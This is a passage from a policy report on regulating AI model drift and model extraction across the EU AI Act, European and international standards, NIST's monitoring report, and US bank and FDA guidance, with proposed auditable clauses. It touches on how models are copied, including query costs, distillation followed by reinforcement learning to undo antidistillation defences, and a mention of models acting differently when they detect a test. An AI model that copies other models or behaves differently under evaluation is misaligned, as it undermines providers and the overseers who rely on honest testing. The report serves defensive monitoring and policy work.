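| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
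| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the postponed chapter. But that chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so in practice Article 72 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

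The amendment also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The earlier wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026 that listed what every plan must include. The Commission now has to issue only guidance with a template, which the new preamble describes as voluntary. Every provider must still write a plan and keep it in the system's technical documentation. Providers have more flexibility, but regulators no longer have a fixed list to check plans against. The guidance is due only three months before the first duties apply.

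High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold by that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Suppose a lender puts a credit model into service in 2026 and it has drifted badly by 2029. The model stays exempt if the lender leaves it alone. Rebuilding it with new inputs might count as a significant change and bring it under the full Act, while adjusting a threshold probably would not. Some owners will therefore have a reason to make a smaller repair than the model needs, or none.

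A "substantial modification" to a system that the Act already covers can require a new assessment of whether it complies. The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the first assessment, so a provider that expects drift has good reason to describe its planned retraining there.

Under a further amendment, high-risk systems that meet the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This could weaken the rules on extraction, because the act covers the security of software and hardware products in general, and a provider might satisfy it without considering whether customers could copy the model.

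### European standards, mostly in draft

Because the Act leaves so much open, its practical meaning will depend on harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the Commission has asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, and in October 2025 they adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

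One result is EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as published. It covers how a provider organises its work, which under the Act includes post-market monitoring. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging, went out for comment in May.

The standards on accuracy and robustness, which matter most for drift, are further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing from the Serbian standards institute ISS, shows that a joint draft, prEN 18229-2, passed committee stages in January and May 2026. A listing with the same title from the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for separate projects on accuracy (EN 18229-4) and robustness (EN 18229-5). DIN also lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027, still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but with a summary about transparency. The committee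 has probably moved accuracy and robustness into the new parts. If so, they became separate projects only sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply.

Work on security has gone faster. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also called prEN 18282, is a draft cybersecurity standard that went out for comment in May. It defines a confidentiality attack, which the Act does not, as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting or reconstructing sensitive information about its training data, its parameters or its "proprietary system behaviour". One note to the definition names model extraction, and another explains that such attacks exploit a system's observable outputs and interfaces. The reference to behaviour should bring distillation within the definition.

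Clause 10.4 of the draft groups the measures against confidentiality attacks under the five verbs from Article 15. A bank that sells credit scores could try to prevent attacks by rounding the scores and checking who opens an account, and to detect them by comparing each customer's queries with normal traffic. It could respond by suspending an account, and resolve the problem by removing the interface feature the attacker used. The draft defines control as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, which the bank might do by retraining the model so that the stolen copy matches it less well.

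The draft also has a clause on testing for confidentiality attacks, and its stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure works. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows the clause beginning and ending on one page, so it is unlikely to contain detailed thresholds. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure if they justify the choice in their documentation.

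The draft may still change, according to its cover. It is meant for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems may use it. It covers only security risks specific to AI, which excludes drift that no attacker caused.

### International standards that anyone can adopt

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation follows it. Its guidance explains that data drift or concept drift can change a system's performance even if the system does not learn in use, and that monitoring can show when to retrain. It also lists model stealing among the threats specific to AI. The organisation sets its own measures and limits, so a certificate is evidence of a working process but gives a customer little evidence that a particular model still performs well.

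ISO/IEC 27090 is a companion text on security threats to AI systems. CEN and CENELEC took their definition of data poisoning from it and cited it as a draft in May 2026. Because it is a guidance document, organisations will not be able to certify against it.

In January 2026, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, announced EN 304 223, a voluntary standard on securing AI that grew out of a British government code of practice. Developers who follow it must protect any query interface they offer to outsiders, for example by limiting the rate of queries to make reverse engineering harder. The standard also advises operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by data drift. A rate limit is a reasonable minimum, though it has the weaknesses already described.

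### What NIST learned about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, examines why monitoring is difficult but imposes no duties. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through their references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme. This method shows which problems practitioners notice, but not how common or harmful each one is.

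Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure.
- Human factors monitoring concerns how people interact with the system, including whether it is transparent to them.
- Security monitoring looks for exposure to attacks and misuse.
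- Compliance monitoring compares the system with laws and standards.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide effects on human wellbeing.

Drift falls under functionality, where the difficulties include detecting drift at all, establishing a baseline and obtaining ground truth. A missing baseline was also the problem with the outside evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model. Participants worried less about what to measure in this category than about how to measure it. For compliance, they worried more about what to measure, which fits the state of the EU's standards.

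Other barriers affect every category. Participants wanted standards to check their monitoring against, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Rao and colleagues cite work warning that inconsistent metrics can produce misleading performance figures. The cited work also notes that ISO standards and the AI Act define an AI system differently, a practical problem for a company that hopes to use one set of documents for both.

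Privacy can also hinder monitoring. The logs that would reveal drift or copying may contain personal data, and a provider's promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the logs. Organisations that rely on a supplier's application also often cannot see what it does with their data.

Extraction would fit under security monitoring, but the only barrier listed specifically for that category is deceptive behaviour, such as a model acting differently when it detects a test. Extraction may be missing because the workshops took place in April and May 2025, before Anthropic and the US government published their accounts of large copying campaigns.

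### Guidance for American banks

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The two other federal banking regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted the same guidance.

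The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the new letter, advises banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. If the results stay outside the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

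The guidance is not binding on banks. The regulators state that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets each bank decide how often to review its models.

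The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It covers a fraud classifier of the kind this report has followed, but not a chatbot that answers customers. The OCC announced in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

The guidance does not mention model theft. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rely on a model's output. If a rival copied a bank's fraud classifier, the bank would lose money but its decisions would not change, so the loss would not count as model risk.

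### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

US medical device law deals most directly with repairing a drifted model. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a significantly changed device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

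In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe each intended change, give a protocol for making it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to recalibrate it for each hospital every year, and commit to releasing an update only if recall on recent patients does not fall.

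The statute is binding, but manufacturers choose whether to submit a plan, and the guidance contains only recommendations. A plan speeds up repairs but does not require anyone to look for drift, and a manufacturer that never updates its model does not need one.

In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA listed performance drift and model stealing among the threats manufacturers should consider. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of these devices in use, including how to detect drift.

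### How specific the texts are

| Text | Force | On drift | On extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent performance and lifetime monitoring, no limits | Undefined "confidentiality attacks" |
| EN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | In preparation | Likely place for detailed rules | Not their subject |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Out of scope | Named, with five kinds of measure and a testing clause |
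| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Named in guidance | Named in guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft guidance in May 2026 | Not its main subject | Advice on AI-specific threats |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Log analysis advised | Protection of the interface, such as rate limits |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Research report | Barriers to detection | Not among the barriers |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | Monitoring against the bank's own limits | Absent |
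| US device law and FDA guidance | Binding statute, optional plans | Retraining that the FDA has approved in advance | Named only in a draft |

The American texts are the most practical on drift because they link changes in performance to repairs, but the bank or manufacturer proposes the limits. prEN 18282 is much stronger on extraction than the other texts. None of the published texts gives a figure for how far performance may fall or how much copying a defence must prevent.

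## What a testable requirement could contain

An auditor can check a requirement only if it specifies a quantity, a way to measure it, a limit, and the action required when the result passes that limit. The EU AI Act's phrase "perform consistently throughout their lifecycle" contains none of these. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds.

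### Clauses on drift

The table shows what a drift requirement might look like for the hospital's infection model, whose precision fell from 47% to 14% as the infection became rarer. The limits and deadlines are illustrative.

| Clause | Example | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Recall of 80% and precision of 47% in the first three months at this hospital | Recalculate both from the stored cases |
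| Metrics | Recall and precision, overall and for patients over 65 | Compare them with the decisions staff base on the flags |
| Labelled sample | Infection tests for 865 random patients a month | Count the tests and inspect how the hospital drew the sample |
| Alarm | Precision more than 10 points below the baseline | Feed the monitor old cases with an artificial decline |
| Response | Pipeline check within two days, repair or written justification within 30 | Compare the dates in the log |
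| Withdrawal | Return to manual screening if the model does no better | Ask for the results of manual screening |

The baseline should come from where the model is used. Pythia's recall of 0.991 came from cross-validation on a single year's data, so using it as the baseline would have made recall appear to collapse in the first year of service. The owner should also record the result from before release, because a model may already have lost accuracy between training and release, and a baseline from its first months of use would hide that loss.

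A requirement needs to pair metrics, because a provider that only has to keep recall above 80% can meet the requirement by flagging every patient. Some workshop participants raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter from the American Medical Informatics Association, also calls for measures beyond accuracy, including clinical outcomes, safety and equity.

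### How many labels

If a model's accuracy is p, the number of random labelled cases needed to estimate it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 cases. The infection model is about 90% accurate at a prevalence of 2%, so this sample is large enough to estimate its accuracy. But only about 17 of the 865 patients will be infected. If the model flags 14 of those 17, its measured recall is 82%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 57% to 96%, so the hospital would still have little idea how many infections the model misses.

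A clause must therefore also set the number of positive cases. Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 infected patients, which at a prevalence of 2% means testing 12,300 patients at random. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month would need about a year. Checking subgroups takes still more patients, because the accuracy estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of the 865 patients has a margin of about 6 points.

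The hospital could use fewer tests by sampling more heavily among patients who score just below the threshold, where missed infections are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still test some low-scoring patients at random, because some missed cases may be far below the threshold. At the bank, for example, fraudsters who had learned to imitate ordinary payments would get low scores, so a sample concentrated near the threshold would miss most of them.

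Hospitals could also pool their data. AMIA recommends that institutions share data for aggregate reporting, and twelve hospitals of this size could together measure recall every month. But the pooled figure would hide a failure at one hospital, such as a change of diagnosis codes.

### Alarm limits and the burden of proof

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose to treat the alarm as a statistical test. Let M₀ be the model's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest acceptable drop, which the user sets according to what would matter clinically. The monitor raises an alarm if the data show convincingly that

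M₀ − M₁ > τ

They keep this test separate from tests for a change in the data.

Suppose M₀ is 90%, τ is 3 points and the owner labels 865 cases a month. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when measured accuracy is below about 85.1%. If true accuracy has fallen to 84%, a monthly test detects the decline about four times in five. If it has fallen to 86%, which is also below the 87% limit, the test detects it less than a quarter of the time. A clause therefore has to state how large a decline the monitor must detect, how reliably it must do so, and how often it may raise a false alarm. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for their monitor covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

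Owners also benefit from collecting few labels under this form of test. With 100 cases instead of 865, the alarm would go off only if measured accuracy fell below 81.5%. A regulator could instead require the owner to show that accuracy is still above 87%, which would take a measured accuracy of at least 88.9% on 865 cases, or 92.5% on 100. But a model still at 90% would fail this test about one month in seven even with 865 cases, so failure should lead to more labelling before anyone withdraws the model.

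Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. A deadline for responding solves part of this problem, but it should not always depend on the final outcome. A lender that learns about defaults after a year could set a limit on the share of borrowers who miss their first payment, which it can check earlier.

The withdrawal clause should name the fallback in advance and require the owner to switch to it if the model performs no better than the fallback, or if the deadline passes without a repair or a written reason.

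### Clauses on copying

The owner should record what each interface returns, such as labels, probabilities (and to how many decimals), logits or reasoning text. The record should also list the options that users can combine, since one such combination exposed an OpenAI model's output layer. The auditor checks the record by querying the interface.

The owner should then specify what kind of copy it means and estimate how many queries and how much money it would take to make one. If the bank's classifier is a logistic regression with 40 inputs and the interface returns precise probabilities, a rival needs 41 queries. At one cent per query, the copy would cost 41 cents, so the bank must either return less information or accept the risk.

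For larger models, the estimate should come from a test by an authorised team. The team could buy access as an ordinary customer, train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 answers, and report how often each copy agrees with the original on new cases. Staff who watch for copying should not know about the test, so it also measures detection. Teams that copy a language model should follow distillation with reinforcement learning, because that step undid most of the damage from antidistillation sampling. The owner should repeat the test at least yearly because attacks are improving quickly.

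Detection has to work across accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, including nonstop use and sudden changes in identifying metadata. However, an honest customer's automated agents may also run all night. A clause should therefore require the provider to measure both the share of planted campaigns it catches and the share of harmless groups it flags. The clause should not demand near-perfect results on both, because Khilar showed that this is impossible when some honest groups behave exactly like copiers.

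### Blocked and misled users

Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information on how developers respond to breaches of their policies, or on whether users can appeal. A workable clause would give a blocked user notice, a general reason, review by a person within a set number of days, and a refund if the block was wrong. Counting successful appeals would understate the number of wrongful blocks, because many users would leave without appealing. The provider could instead review a random sample of 200 blocked accounts. If 10 turned out to be harmless, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take 3 points.

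By contrast, the US advisory recommends that providers alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, since a copier who knew would switch accounts. The options range from giving correct information through a different line of reasoning to sending the user to a weaker model. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are worse than they should be.

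Users cannot appeal a block they don't know about. One compromise would let providers secretly vary the wording of a correct answer and the steps leading to it, but require them to notify users before moving them to a weaker model. The notice would give copiers some warning, but a hospital or a bank should not have to guess which model it is using. Providers should also log every secret change so that an auditor can examine a random sample.

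### One log for drift and copying

Monitors for drift and for copying need much of the same information about each query: the time, account, input, output and model version. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), the agencies' guidance names data drift as one of three main risks to AI data, along with maliciously modified data and weaknesses in the data supply chain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the Act treats unintentional causes of failure as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. But a surge of strange queries doesn't show whether its cause is deliberate, so the teams monitoring for drift and for copying should investigate it together.

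An attempt to copy a model can set off a drift alarm even when the real customers have not changed. Suppose the bank scores 10,000 payments a day, split 50%, 30% and 20% among three groups in which its classifier's error rates are 2%, 5% and 30%. A rival trying to copy the classifier adds 2,500 invented payments a day, all in the third group. The shares become 40%, 24% and 36%. The population stability index rises to 0.13, above the usual limit of 0.1, and the error rate estimated by importance weighting rises from 8.5% to 12.8%.

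The invented payments can then damage the next model. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 real payments in the third group are fraudulent, a rate of 10%. Invented payments never lead to a chargeback, so a careless pipeline would label all 2,500 as genuine. The apparent fraud rate would drop to 4.4%, and the retrained classifier would let more real fraud through, even though the rival never meant to poison the training data.

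The bank should flag suspicious queries in the log rather than delete them, because deleting them all could remove the first evidence of real drift. It should report drift results with and without the flagged queries, and retrain the model only on completed payments.

### How long to keep the log

Keeping query logs for longer helps in monitoring both drift and stealing, because loan defaults and evidence of copying can emerge months after the queries. But it also increases the risk to users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough, since Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and details of a user's activity can help identify that user.

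The two monitors need different parts of the log, which reduces the conflict. Drift monitoring needs full inputs and outcomes, but only for a random sample. If 5% of borrowers default, a lender needs a sample of about 4,920 loans to collect 246 defaults, and it can delete the other borrowers' inputs from the monitoring log much sooner. Detecting copiers requires data on every account, but much of it can be query counts, times, payment details and broad topics. A clause could let operators keep full text for a month, and the sample and account data for longer.

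Deleting the text would hamper some investigations. The provider could still see that a group of accounts had worked together, but not what they had asked for.

Sharing information between companies raises similar problems. The US agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity, because copiers spread their requests across these companies. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would convene them or what legal protection they would have. A clause could limit sharing to indicators such as network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, and exclude the text of users' questions.

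### Access for outside auditors

An outside auditor, much like someone trying to copy a model, sends thousands of varied and unusual questions from a few accounts and stores the answers. If the provider blocks the auditor, the audit ends. If it secretly alters the answers, the auditor measures the defence instead of the model and may report a decline that ordinary users never experience. A comparison such as the one between the March and June versions of GPT-4 would then be hard to interpret.

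The agencies' advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to the model. This helps only people the provider recognises as researchers. A requirement could create registered access for academics and journalists as well as for firms that the provider pays. Registered users would get a fixed model version, unaltered answers and an agreed number of queries. The Frontier Model Forum agrees in principle that measures against distillation should not impede legitimate research.

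A provider that knows who the registered auditors are can treat them better than other customers, so an auditor should also buy ordinary accounts and ask the same questions there. If the model is about 90% accurate, 1,000 questions through each route would be enough to reveal an accuracy gap of about 3 percentage points. Audits also need to be repeated, because a single evaluation cannot detect drift. One workshop participant said that outside evaluations are "often one-off events".

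### Fixed limits or duties of process

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, calls for vendor standards in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). These would include performance metrics, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to tell users how a device is performing. The letter also proposes that the FDA's system for reporting harm, which now has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, should record how stable an algorithm is and whether patients differ from those in its training data.

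Manufacturers prefer process requirements. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA and the endoscope maker Olympus oppose a separate framework for AI. They argue that existing quality-management rules already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. The Health Innovation Alliance wants requirements to increase with risk, from light oversight of administrative tools to mandatory studies of high-risk devices.

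The manufacturers are right that a second system could duplicate the first, but complaints are a poor way to find drift. A patient whose infection the model missed will rarely know that a model was involved. Voluntary planning has also fallen short. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Participants in NIST's workshops also asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

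A single legal limit would not suit all models, because a recall of 80% might be excellent for one disease and dangerous for another. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that standards written today may not be sufficient in a year. The law could instead specify how to measure performance, including the sample's precision and the alarm's error rates, and let each provider declare its own baseline and tolerance τ before release. The provider would not be allowed to loosen either after an alarm. Regulators would need to set minimum performance levels for the most dangerous uses, since a provider might otherwise declare a tolerance so wide that no alarm ever sounds.

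The Hospital Association also suggests letting vendors that submit detailed monitoring plans cover several uses of a device in fewer applications to the FDA. This would probably do more for monitoring than a duty alone, because vendors would gain from a good plan. However, the association would exempt software that only supports clinicians' decisions, even though such software can drift just as badly.

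### Who does the work and who pays

Rao and colleagues say the field has not agreed on several questions, including who should monitor a system and who should fix it. The Hospital Association says vendors must answer for the tools they sell, partly because hospitals cannot see inside them. It adds that rural hospitals often lack the staff for monitoring, so many have not adopted AI tools at all. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring instead of clinicians, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

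Both groups would save money under that arrangement, but their argument is still sound for anything that requires knowledge of the model, though not for labels, which only the hospital can supply. If checking a record takes five minutes, 865 records take 72 hours, or nearly half of one employee's working month. A vendor with 100 client hospitals could ask each for nine records and detect a general decline, but would miss a fault at a single site.

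| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and limits | Declares them for each use | Confirms them on its own cases |
| Labels | Designs the sample and pays for the work | Supplies outcomes |
| Alarm | Runs the monitor and warns every customer affected | Reports changes in its data, such as new codes |
| Response | Repairs the model | Can stop using it at once, without penalty |
| Copying | Detects it across accounts | Watches its own users |

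If providers had to pay for monitoring, they would probably pass the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, as the Hospital Association notes vendors have often done with application fees. Hospitals would still benefit, because the cost would be spread over all of a vendor's customers and a rural hospital would not have to hire its own specialist.

Most of the work of countering copying falls to the provider because only it sees every account, but it can't tell a deployer's individual users apart. Suppose a software company builds a chatbot on another company's model, and one of the chatbot's 5,000 users is copying the model. The provider sees a single busy account, and blocking it would cut off 4,999 honest users. The contract should therefore require the software company to look for copying among its own users and act on warnings, and require the provider to warn the company before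 blocking the whole account, except in an emergency.
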